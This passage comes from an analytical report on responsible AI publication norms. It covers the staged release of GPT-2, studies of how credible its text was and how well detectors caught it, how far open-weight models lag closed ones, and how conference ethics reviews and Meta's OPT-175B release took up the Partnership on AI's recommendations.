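A delay can help if somebody builds a defence in the meantime, as guests said at the 2019 dinner. It doesn't have to stop every attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider everyone who might misuse a result, not just the most capable. Most scammers can't train their own model, and some will keep using older methods if the new one takes months of work.

Supporters and critics of withholding research can both accept that it hinders amateurs more than states. They still disagree about how much harm amateurs would do and how much defenders lose by waiting for the research.

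*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) attributes the dispute to different beliefs about the risks, whether restriction works, and what is coming next.

| Question | Reason to favour openness | Reason to favour caution |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main risk? | A few rich organisations and countries control AI | Malicious people cause serious or even catastrophic harm |
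| Does restriction work? | Another group will soon release the same thing | Even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare |
| What is coming next? | Much more dangerous systems are a long way off, so new norms can wait | They are coming soon, so the field should practise now |

The argument in the last row, for practising on a harmless case, largely no longer applies in 2026 because models that find and exploit software flaws are now sold commercially. Whether restriction works is still disputed.

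Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that AI researchers were never as open as the argument implied. Few consistently released systems that others could run, and many left out data or code for practical or commercial reasons. Some people who objected when OpenAI withheld a model for safety were therefore already used to colleagues withholding parts of their work for these other reasons.

### When does publication help attackers more?

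Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Two questions determine the help to attackers.

Publication gives attackers little help if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept the excuse, common among researchers, that a rival will soon publish the same result, because every laboratory could use it and then all of them would publish. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

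To misuse research, attackers have to notice it and understand it, and they may need money or skills that the paper doesn't supply. Some defensive research also helps attackers. For example, they can learn how to evade a detector by reading a description of it.

The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what researchers release. A new idea helps skilled groups that nearly had it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

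Defenders also benefit only if the knowledge is new to them and they can apply it. A warning helps them if it identifies one hidden flaw among thousands, but not if it describes a misuse that everyone can foresee. Other factors are how many more people will start working on a defence, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it.

The table applies these factors to a flaw in a web browser and to a method for imitating voices. By 2019, criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone.

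| Factor | Browser flaw | Voice imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it themselves? | Often, since finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery | Rarely, though some could rebuild it from a paper |
| Can they use what the authors publish? | Easily, if it includes working attack code | Easily, if it includes a finished program |
| Does the warning tell defenders something new? | Yes, since nobody knows where all the flaws are | Not much, since impersonation is the obvious misuse |
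| Who will work on a defence? | The company that makes the browser | Banks, telephone companies and detection researchers, none of them in charge |
| Is there an effective defence? | Yes, a patch that removes the flaw, often within weeks | Only partial ones, such as calling back on a known number |
| How does it spread? | Automatic updates | Every company has to retrain its staff |

Publishing the browser flaw will usually help defenders more than attackers, at least once the company has had time to prepare a patch. The voice method will probably help attackers more if published, because it exploits people's ability to recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few people would want to change. Software might detect a fake voice, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and interrupting some genuine ones.

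Shevlane and Dafoe think computer security is a misleading model for AI. The GROVER team, Socher and Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2, all borrowed arguments from it. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking many. But a month is enough in computer security because programmers can often write a patch in that time. In other fields, it can be harder to protect against misuse. A researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key could offer no simple remedy except replacing the whole system. Similarly, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help people build bunkers that better protect them from nuclear weapons.

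Disclosure is becoming riskier even in software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw, and AI helps them exploit it before the update arrives.

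Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They do not estimate that fraction, and they leave out the other benefits of science, which could still outweigh the harm. Their rule about rivals is a good way to choose norms for all laboratories, but a laboratory that wants to predict the effect of its own delay must consider how soon a rival will publish.

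### How convincing was GPT-2?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early experiment, a person picked out good stories, as a propagandist might. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group found these stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

Kreps and McCain's later experiment, described by Solaiman and colleagues, removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three versions of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of a newspaper article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

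| Parameters | Public release in 2019 | Average credibility (1 to 10) | Equivalent average rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | May | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not. By August, OpenAI had therefore released a model nearly as convincing as the one it was still withholding. The largest version did produce slightly more of the best stories, with 19 readers giving it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the middle version.

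The experiment has limits. Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and every story had the same opening. It also measured belief in a single story, not whether a campaign could change anyone's mind. But it is worrying that some readers noticed errors and explained them away, and one found a story credible because it sounded "like something Trump would let happen". None indicated that they suspected a machine had written it.

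### Could software detect it?

OpenAI's first detector used only the words and pairs of words that appeared in a text. Half of the test samples were real, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% for the largest. Accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only its 40 most likely options, which makes the writing more predictable. In November, OpenAI released a stronger detector that was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model.

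A detector of machine-written text that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. It flags 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also 49,500 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the detector would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human-written ones.

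Attackers can also make detection harder by training the model further. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism researchers trained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and found that its output mostly matched each ideology. GROVER, used as a detector, missed most of the fakes, although it rarely flagged human writing. The Middlebury team thought such a detector could still expose a campaign. If it flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network, investigators have good reason to look more closely, because so few human posts are flagged by mistake.

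The detection work also bears on whether defenders need the model itself. GROVER's developers thought they did, because in their tests a text generator was the best detector of its own writing. Solaiman and colleagues' best detector, however, was built on RoBERTa, a language model that isn't designed to write text, and it beat a detector built on a version of GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. It had to be trained on many samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had been publishing samples from all four sizes of the model since May.

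Those samples had to include the largest model's writing, because detectors trained on the smaller models did worse against the larger ones. Defenders who train detectors only on the models released early may therefore be unprepared for the last one. A developer can largely avoid this by publishing samples from the model it is withholding, which weakens the argument that defenders need the weights, at least for detecting generated text.

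### Did anyone misuse it?

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found people discussing ways to misuse GPT-2, such as for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written code to do it. Most seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, announcing that a model is too risky to release can draw the attention of people who want to misuse it.

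This kind of monitoring can catch careless amateurs but not professionals. Solaiman and colleagues admit they could not rule out work by sophisticated criminals or states, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

There are at least four possible reasons for the lack of visible misuse:

- Staged release kept the best model away from people who would have abused it.
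- GPT-2 was not useful enough. It still took a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently.
- Spammers and propagandists already had cheaper methods.
- People did misuse it, but where OpenAI could not see them.

The quiet forums are no better evidence that staged release reduced misuse than that GPT-2 was harmless all along, because OpenAI would have seen much the same thing in either case. To tell the two apart, it would have needed a comparison, such as a similar model that somebody released in full in February.

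The closest thing to a test of withholding is the copy of GPT-2 that the Brown students published in August. Anyone could download this copy, which was the same size as the original, for more than two months before OpenAI released its own model, and OpenAI still reported no significant misuse in November. This suggests that withholding the largest model for those last months prevented little misuse, at least by attackers OpenAI could observe. The evidence is weak, because two months is a short time and criminals may not have known about the copy.

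### How quickly did others copy GPT-2?

| 2019 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Announced GROVER, shared the larger versions on request, and published them some months later |
| June | Connor Leahy, Technical University of Munich | Announced an attempted copy of the largest GPT-2, then decided not to release it |
| August | Brown University students | Published a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, including the weights |
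| August | Nvidia | Trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters |
| September | Salesforce | Published CTRL |

Copying GPT-2 was possible but not easy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy complained about contradictory documentation for Google's AI chips and problems he could solve only by trial and error. He had free access to the chips, but a spammer would have had to pay for them. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and they published their copy so that others could build on it.

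OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for almost nine months, but another group published a replica after about six. Most of the other groups that had replicated GPT-2 by then kept their versions private, so attackers couldn't use them. Withholding a model therefore limits public access only until one group that can replicate it decides to publish.

### How long would a delay last in 2026?

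The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough answer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open model to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, which was 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

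By December 3, Kimi still led the open models, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap measured on a release day is therefore at its smallest, and it grows until the next strong open model appears.

Most other estimates of how far open models lag are longer. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

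| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Raschka, four other major open models | 71 to 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Four months on average since January 2026 |
| Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. Based on these figures, if a leading company withholds a capability, somebody else will probably publish weights with similar abilities within two to ten months.

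That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Companies may have reached the same level privately before they released anything, as Raschka notes, so a model that never goes on sale could stay ahead for longer. All of these figures describe general ability, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly, especially when a developer removes it, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking.

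Delaying publication by a few months allows enough time to patch most browsers, but not to change how every company checks that a caller is really the boss. A delay by one developer therefore works best where a quick technical fix exists, but publication is also least dangerous in those cases. Where defences take years, a single company can give defenders a head start but can't wait until they are ready.

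The effect of restraint would last longer if several developers practiced it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3. If Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the gap on Raschka's measure might have been nearly twice as long. This is the practical argument for norms shared by the whole field, but such norms are difficult because they would have to bind competitors in rival countries.

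### Do these norms threaten free inquiry?

Caution may narrow what scientists feel free to study, even if it reduces misuse. The Partnership on AI accepts that, under its recommendations, researchers might feel pressure to choose only projects with a clear social benefit, and reviewers might misunderstand harmless work and reject it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also considered whether its own proposals would constrain innovation.

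The Partnership replies that it mainly asks researchers to disclose more, not less. It concedes that redaction and staged release arguably go against scientific norms of openness, so it wants them to be rare and the tradeoff constantly reviewed.

This answers the charge of secrecy well but does less to protect the freedom to choose a topic, since the early reviews that the Partnership recommends can end a project before it starts. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that early assessment might threaten openness less, since a team that avoids a dangerous project has no dangerous results to withhold. But it may threaten inquiry more than redaction does, because other scientists who read a redacted paper know that the work exists and can argue about the redactions. If a team abandons an idea after a meeting, nobody outside will know about it or be able to check whether the team's fears were justified.

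How much freedom a researcher loses when her work is held back depends on who makes the decision. She loses none if she changes her own mind after talking to colleagues, but she loses some if her manager cancels the project because it might embarrass the company. The Partnership's recommendations give her no way to appeal her manager's decision.

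## What did conferences and journals adopt, and did it change researchers' behaviour?

Several large AI conferences now ask authors about the effects of their work and send flagged papers to a separate group of ethics reviewers. Little of this came from the Partnership's white paper. NeurIPS had begun a year before it was published, the language-technology conferences adapted the NeurIPS checklist, and the clearest example of a publisher acting on the white paper is one journal. The effect on researchers also looks small. When NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements, about two thirds of its papers had none, and very few authors described doing anything to reduce the harms they listed.

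### The rules that came first

In 2020, NeurIPS required each of its more than 9,000 submissions to include a broader impact statement covering effects "both positive and negative". It also let reviewers flag papers for a new ethics review. In its white paper, the Partnership on AI describes the impact statement requirement as a recent pilot, alongside the staged release of GPT-2, so in this case the conference influenced the Partnership.

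The compulsory statement lasted one year. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and social effects, and encouraged authors to discuss possible harms without requiring it. When NeurIPS (2021) announced the checklist, it credited several sources, including templates for documenting datasets and AI systems, guidance from the Association for Computing Machinery, and NAACL's ethics review questions. The white paper, published about six weeks after the March announcement, was not among them.

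The people involved may still have carried ideas between the two projects. Deborah Raji organised the December 2020 NeurIPS workshop with Rosie Campbell of the Partnership, then co-chaired the conference's ethics review in 2021 and 2022.

The NeurIPS checklist spread to other conferences. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-technology conferences, based its own checklist largely on it. ACL Rolling Review also expects authors to discuss their work's limitations and possible social effects. This expectation resembles the white paper's first recommendation, but ACL Rolling Review adopted it by following NeurIPS.

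### One journal that cited the white paper

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published an editorial called *How to be responsible in AI publication* in May 2021, the same month as the white paper. According to Srikumar and colleagues, the editorial cited the white paper and announced that the journal would ask some authors for an ethical statement. Liesbeth Venema, who worked at the journal, had contributed to the white paper.

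The requirement covers papers that involve identifying or detecting people or groups, including through behavioural or socio-economic data. It was still in force in December 2022, when Srikumar and colleagues listed it among current practices.

This rule is much narrower than what the Partnership wanted, which was some discussion of consequences in every paper. It would cover the face-reading research that caused the Springer dispute. It would probably not have covered an algorithm that predicts which chemicals are poisonous, or GPT-2, because a text generator doesn't identify anyone. But authors can easily tell whether the rule applies to them, and a paper on a faster sorting method doesn't need a paragraph about social effects.

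### What the venues ask for now

The table gives the most recent rule for each venue, with its year.

| Venue | What authors do | Relation to the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Complete a checklist and consider possible harms, with no dedicated section required | Grew out of the conference's own 2020 rule |
| ICML, 2025 | Address relevant concerns in an impact statement | Resembles it |
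| ACL venues, 2025 | Complete a checklist, which becomes public if the paper is accepted | Adapted from the NeurIPS checklist |
| ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, 2022 | Acknowledge a code of ethics, and discuss ethics only where necessary | Resembles it loosely |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022 | Write a statement if the paper involves identifying people | Cites it |

Under the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, the conference rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist, but it is more lenient about the content. In its handbook for the main track, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about possible harms. The instruction to reward openness is very close to the fifth recommendation, although the white paper also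 recommended that a poor discussion of harms count against a paper.

NeurIPS lets authors discuss harms anywhere in a paper, but the main text, including any such discussion, can't exceed nine pages. Authors who are short of room must therefore cut something else or put the harms in an appendix, where fewer people will read them. The Partnership had asked for flexible page limits to avoid this. ICML may be closer to that idea. besthub.dev's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*, an unofficial summary, lists impact statements among the parts of a paper with no page limit. ICML's own 2025 guidance tells authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to address the issue in the impact statement.

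The NeurIPS code of ethics also covers releases. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The conference doesn't accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. These rules overlap with the Partnership's ideas about terms of use and coordinated disclosure. The code's reading list on social impact includes the Partnership's later guidance on synthetic media, but not the white paper.

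Under the same code, authors are expected to provide enough information to reproduce their results, which can include model weights. Those with a risky model have to work out for themselves how to satisfy both demands.

ACL Rolling Review has gone furthest in attaching consequences to checklist answers. Its checklist asks about potential impacts and computing costs, two of the items in the white paper's first recommendation, and a misleading answer can get a paper rejected without review. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains that the checklists of accepted papers also become public from 2025, so readers can compare authors' answers with their papers. Making the answers public may lead authors to answer more carefully, but it may also make them more guarded.

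Whether the big computer vision conferences had acted by 2022 depends on whether setting ethical expectations is enough or ethics review is required. Bengio and colleagues listed CVPR, a leading vision conference, among those that had taken steps to establish ethical expectations. A year later, Srikumar and colleagues wrote that top vision conferences had yet to introduce ethics review. Both can be right if CVPR had told authors what it expected but had no reviewers to check. The lack of review would be odd, because vision researchers build much of the technology for recognising faces, while NeurIPS publishes a lot of mathematics.

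### What authors wrote when they had to

The most detailed research on impact statements covers NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact for the Very First Time* (2020), Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed authors about the new requirement to include a statement. Most respondents had spent less than two hours on theirs. Many were sceptical of the requirement, and some felt they lacked the expertise to meet it.

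Two hours may be enough, since the Partnership's own rule of proportionality means a minor advance may need only a sentence and a citation. The timing is a bigger problem. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), from the Stanford group behind that review, calls conference requirements worthwhile but objects that they apply only at the end of the research, when a few hours of reflection are unlikely to change the data or the model.

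In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Margarita Boyarskaya, Alexandra Olteanu and Kate Crawford examined a sample of the 2020 statements, taken from preprints, and found that authors often treated a technical advance as a social benefit in itself and overlooked people the work might affect. At a workshop in 2022, Boyarskaya said that some authors blamed harm on biased data that somebody else might feed into the system. Others listed benefits to offset the harms, or confidently declared that there would be no harms.

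Two larger studies came to similar conclusions. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read and analysed a sample of statements, while Carolyn Ashurst and three colleagues used statistics. Srikumar and colleagues say the statistical study covered all the papers, but a workshop report from the same year gives its size as nearly 1,000 statements. Both studies found that some authors engaged much more than others and that authors preferred to write about good effects. The median statement was 136 words long.

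The statements favoured positive effects partly because NeurIPS had asked for both positive and negative ones. In 2021 the conference asked only about negative effects, but more than a third of the statements still discussed positive ones.

### What happened when statements became optional

Liu and colleagues used software to search the final versions of 2,334 papers from NeurIPS 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The median discussion in the main text was 113 words long, slightly shorter than the year before.

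The researchers checked the software by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers in which it had found no discussion of social effects, and they found none either. But the sample was small. If the software had missed a discussion in 10% of those papers, there would still be a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of finding none in 12, and the true share of all papers with a discussion would be about 40%. Even at that rate, most authors dropped the statement as soon as they could.

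Some of them probably had little to say because their papers were pure theory. The result still casts doubt on the Partnership's hope that thinking about consequences would become easier and more habitual with practice. One compulsory year did not create a habit that outlasted the rule, although a year may be too short a test.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements closely.

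| What the authors did | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Discussed positive effects | 36% |
| Warned against using the work in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose | 18% |
| Described malicious users | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce the harm | 11% |
| Said theoretical work would have no effect on society | 7.8% |
| Carried out a way to reduce the harm | 2.2% |

The last figure represents five papers. One team worried about the energy needed to train large models and offered a method that required much less computing. NeurIPS had explicitly asked authors how they would reduce harm, so 11% is low even for proposals. The 2.2% may understate what researchers did, because a team that changed its design early might not have thought to mention it in a statement about remaining harms.

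Authors often passed the problem to others. Some told practitioners to take care without saying how, and some left it to future research. Others said their paper only shared the problems of its field. In one paper on clustering, a method of sorting data into groups, the authors acknowledged that such methods have fairness and privacy problems and said their work added no new ones.

That last move creates a problem for the Partnership, which recommends citing earlier work on shared risks and writing only about what is new. A conscientious author with a small result and an author who made no effort could both write the clustering paper's sentence. A reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing the field well enough to judge whether the paper adds nothing new.

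### How many papers did ethics reviewers examine?

Only a small share of papers go through ethics review, and it very rarely stops one from being published. The NeurIPS figures below cover the main track in 2021, and from 2022 they also include the separate datasets track.

| Conference | Submissions | Papers flagged | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | Eight accepted on conditions, one rejected |
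| NAACL 2021 | Not given | About 150 | Seven accepted on conditions, one of them later rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Chairs recommended rejection or conditions for four dataset papers |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not given |
| ACL 2024 | Not given | 391 | Ethics committee recommended rejecting four |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | Not given |

The 2021 figures come from the conference's own retrospective. A later report on the 2022 workshop for conference organisers gives 300 flagged papers out of "tens of thousands", which makes ethics review look much rarer than it was. The number of papers flagged in 2022 is also uncertain. That year's ethics chairs, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, counted 500 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022), while Chen and colleagues gave 474 a year later.

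In 2021, NeurIPS rejected only one paper from its main track on ethical grounds. The paper needed changes that its authors could not have made in time. The dataset track rejected another that year, partly for ethical reasons. NeurIPS eventually accepted all eight papers on which it had placed conditions.

Few of the flags that NeurIPS reviewers raised concerned the kind of harm that worried the Partnership. Reviewers flagged 52 main-track papers in 2021, 47 in 2022 and 76 in 2023 for inappropriate potential applications and impact, such as effects on human rights. That is about half a percent of submissions each year. Many of the other flags were about privacy, consent, plagiarism or missing documentation.

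The conditions placed on papers followed the same pattern. At NAACL in 2021, most authors whose papers were conditionally accepted had to clarify how they had treated human subjects or whether an institutional review board had approved the study. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that 36 people served on the ethics committee that handled the flagged papers. Reviewers can check these older research ethics requirements against existing rules and documents, but it is much harder to make acceptance conditional on how other people will use a language model years later.

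In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs write that only 75 of the 391 flagged papers needed a full ethics review. A quick look by a chair was enough for most flagged papers, which is a sensible way to spare scarce reviewers. About 20 of the 75 were then rejected or withdrawn. Of the rest, the committee wanted to reject four and found major issues in 27, minor issues in 24 and none in one.

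### Did the reviews change papers?

Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 NeurIPS 2021 papers, nearly all of which were accepted. Reviewers recommended adding something, usually documentation or a fuller discussion, in two thirds of the reviews, and removing something in 6%. They suggested steps to reduce harm in about a quarter.

Some reviewers requested substantial changes. One told authors to remove experiments that predicted whether a face was attractive. Another wanted an example attack removed, a small redaction of the kind the Partnership had in mind. A third objected to a dataset of 80 million images that its creators had withdrawn. The authors agreed to replace it, explaining that they had used it only because an earlier paper had.

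Authors who replied to an ethics review always accepted at least some of its suggestions, but they often didn't reply. Across the whole conference, authors answered 140 of 452 ethics reviews (31%). In the mostly accepted papers that Liu and colleagues studied, they answered 56 of 96 (58%), which leaves a response rate of roughly a quarter for the other reviews. Authors who expected rejection had little reason to discuss ethics with the conference, and this limits how much they can learn from a review.

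NeurIPS checked whether authors had followed the recommendations only when acceptance depended on it, so most of the promises went unchecked. The dataset swap and the promised extra paragraphs are therefore evidence of good intentions. The eight conditional acceptances are the strongest evidence that ethics review changed published work.

Changes in the flagging rate are a poor guide to researchers' behaviour. Chen and colleagues noted that the share of flagged papers fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, and took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But the 2023 form required reviewers to choose a category when they flagged a main-track paper. The 2022 form did not, and 80 flags that year had no category. Excluding those 80, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. NeurIPS (2024) reported a rate of 5.48% for 2024, which by the same reasoning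 would mean that researchers were taking ethics much less seriously.

The drop in flagged dataset papers is more convincing. Reviewers flagged 25% of dataset papers in 2022 (18% by the earlier count) and 11% in 2023, and the flags specified a concern in both years. Of the 81 dataset papers in the earlier count, 31 had confirmed problems, and the chairs rated 25 of these serious and four severe. Authors can learn what reviewers object to most easily with datasets, because the objections concern consent, privacy and documentation. NeurIPS had also published a list of withdrawn datasets for authors to check.

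### The 2022 workshop

In February 2022 the Partnership brought together conference organisers and ethics specialists to compare their experiences. It held the workshop with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of data and AI. Their report, CIFAR, Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), presents five main proposals as a menu for organisers to try:

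1. **Use checklists and open-ended statements together.** Checklists get authors started but can narrow what they look for.
2. **Train authors and reviewers.** The training should consist of exercises instead of lectures, and conferences should share case studies, lists of experts and lists of problematic datasets.
3. **Involve people affected by AI.** Conferences could invite them to speak, and budget for their travel.
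4. **Reward good examples.** Papers that are both technically strong and ethically careful could win prizes, keynote slots or free registration.
5. **Slow down.** Rolling deadlines, or letting authors revise and resubmit, would ease the pressure to publish fast.

The second and fifth proposals address faults that were already evident. In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without naming a concern. The ethics chairs had to check them all by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. An hour of training, or a form with a compulsory comment box, would have saved them much of that work. More time would also help. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, and it did so partly because of the deadline.

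NeurIPS now has something like the fifth proposal for the worst cases. According to its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) gave detailed guidance to authors whose papers it had rejected for gross violations and invited them to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS requires the checklist but not the statement, so it has not followed the first proposal.

Raji told the workshop that differences between conferences' rules make it harder to hold anyone accountable for ethical problems. She said that organisers had begun talking to each other more regularly. The rules have not converged much since then, and those of NeurIPS, ICML and the ACL venues still differ.

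### The admission of low uptake

In December 2022, 19 months after the white paper, Madhulika Srikumar and colleagues reviewed progress in an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They wrote that ethics review had yet to be widely adopted and that most conferences and journals had not started it. Five of the 11 authors, including Srikumar, had contributed to the white paper, which gave them a reason to report success if they could find it.

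They recommended that conferences study how researchers respond to ethics review and publish the results. They also recommended that more conferences, especially those close to applications such as policing and healthcare, try different versions of ethics review. Finally, they suggested that conference organisers, funders, social scientists, public interest advocates and policymakers meet regularly to compare experiences, perhaps starting with an annual workshop at a major conference.

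The first recommendation includes a useful call for clarity, because a conference can't tell whether impact statements work until it says what they are for. If the aim is to make authors think, organisers could survey them. If it is to warn readers, organisers could test whether readers learn anything from the statements. If it is to prevent harm, counting how often authors mention a downside, which Srikumar and colleagues suggest as a preliminary measure, is very weak evidence that the statements work.

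The Partnership on AI's argument for wider adoption is a little circular, because it wanted more conferences to adopt ethics review partly to find out whether it works. That is a good reason to run trials but a weak one for permanent rules. A conference could learn a lot by asking a random half of its authors for a statement when they register a project or an abstract, then comparing the two groups' papers. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on peer review, so its organisers would be familiar with the approach.

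### Box-ticking, resentment and false security

The Partnership warned in its white paper that requirements like these could become a box-ticking exercise, cause resentment, or give people a false sense of security. Experience since 2020 supports all three warnings, though not equally.

Box-ticking is the best-documented response. Many authors spent little time on their statements, many statements were formulaic, and even reviewers ticked the ethics box without saying why. Turning the statement into a checklist made box-ticking easier. Some authors do take the checklist seriously. At NeurIPS in 2024, authors volunteered 234 papers, about 1.3% of the year's submissions, for a trial of an AI assistant that checked them against it (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). AI also makes box-ticking easier, because NeurIPS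 lets authors use any tool to write their papers and a chatbot can produce a fluent paragraph about social effects in seconds.

Researchers' early resentment seems to have done less damage. Some met the 2020 requirement with confusion, scepticism and even hostility, according to the workshop report. Raji attributed this to the "over-the-wall" view, in which researchers hand their results to engineers, who are then responsible for what happens. NeurIPS responded by dropping the compulsory statement and presenting ethics review as educational. It has had no trouble finding volunteers since. The number of ethics reviewers grew from 105 in 2021 to 641 in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025), while submissions slightly more than doubled. But this acceptance came with a weaker rule. In 2026 ethics reviewers can advise but not reject, and only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, in extreme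 cases.

False security is harder to measure, and it may be the most serious of the three. Liu and colleagues suggest that impact statements could backfire on their writers. An author who explains each year that any harm will depend on users, data or future work may come to believe it more firmly. Readers can also be misled, because NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with every accepted paper, even though around 95% of submissions in 2024 never went to an ethics reviewer. In earlier years, the chairs had to search for words such as "surveillance" to find risky papers that everyone else had missed.

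## Did AI companies follow the recommendations, and why was uptake limited?

Meta is the clearest example of a company that followed the white paper. It cited the recommendations when it released the large language model OPT-175B in May 2022. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a similar kind of review without crediting the white paper. The white paper mainly recommends more disclosure, but from 2023 several leading companies began to disclose less about their research, partly for commercial reasons.

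### Two early trials

Some members of the Partnership were trying out ideas from the project before it had produced any recommendations. Solaiman and colleagues gave two examples in a November 2019 footnote: Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL, and the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises manipulated video. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon designed the contest with advice from a Partnership steering committee.

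Neither example is strong evidence of influence. Salesforce published its model with an analysis of how such models could affect society, which resembles the first recommendation, but Solaiman and colleagues don't explain what the project contributed. The steering committee advised on a contest, not on whether to publish something risky.

### Meta and OPT-175B

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, which outsiders could use through OpenAI's paid interface but could not download. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write that they disclosed OPT-175B's training details in line with the Partnership's recommendations for individual researchers and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) also credits the Partnership's recommendations.

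The table compares the paper's main text with the first recommendation.

| What the Partnership asks for | What Meta wrote | Does it meet the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The models roughly match GPT-3 on most tests | Yes |
| Motivation | Researchers outside a few rich laboratories need large models to study | Yes |
| Known safeguards | Methods exist for reducing toxic output, but Meta applied none because it wanted to replicate GPT-3 | Yes, although disclosing a safeguard is easier than using it |
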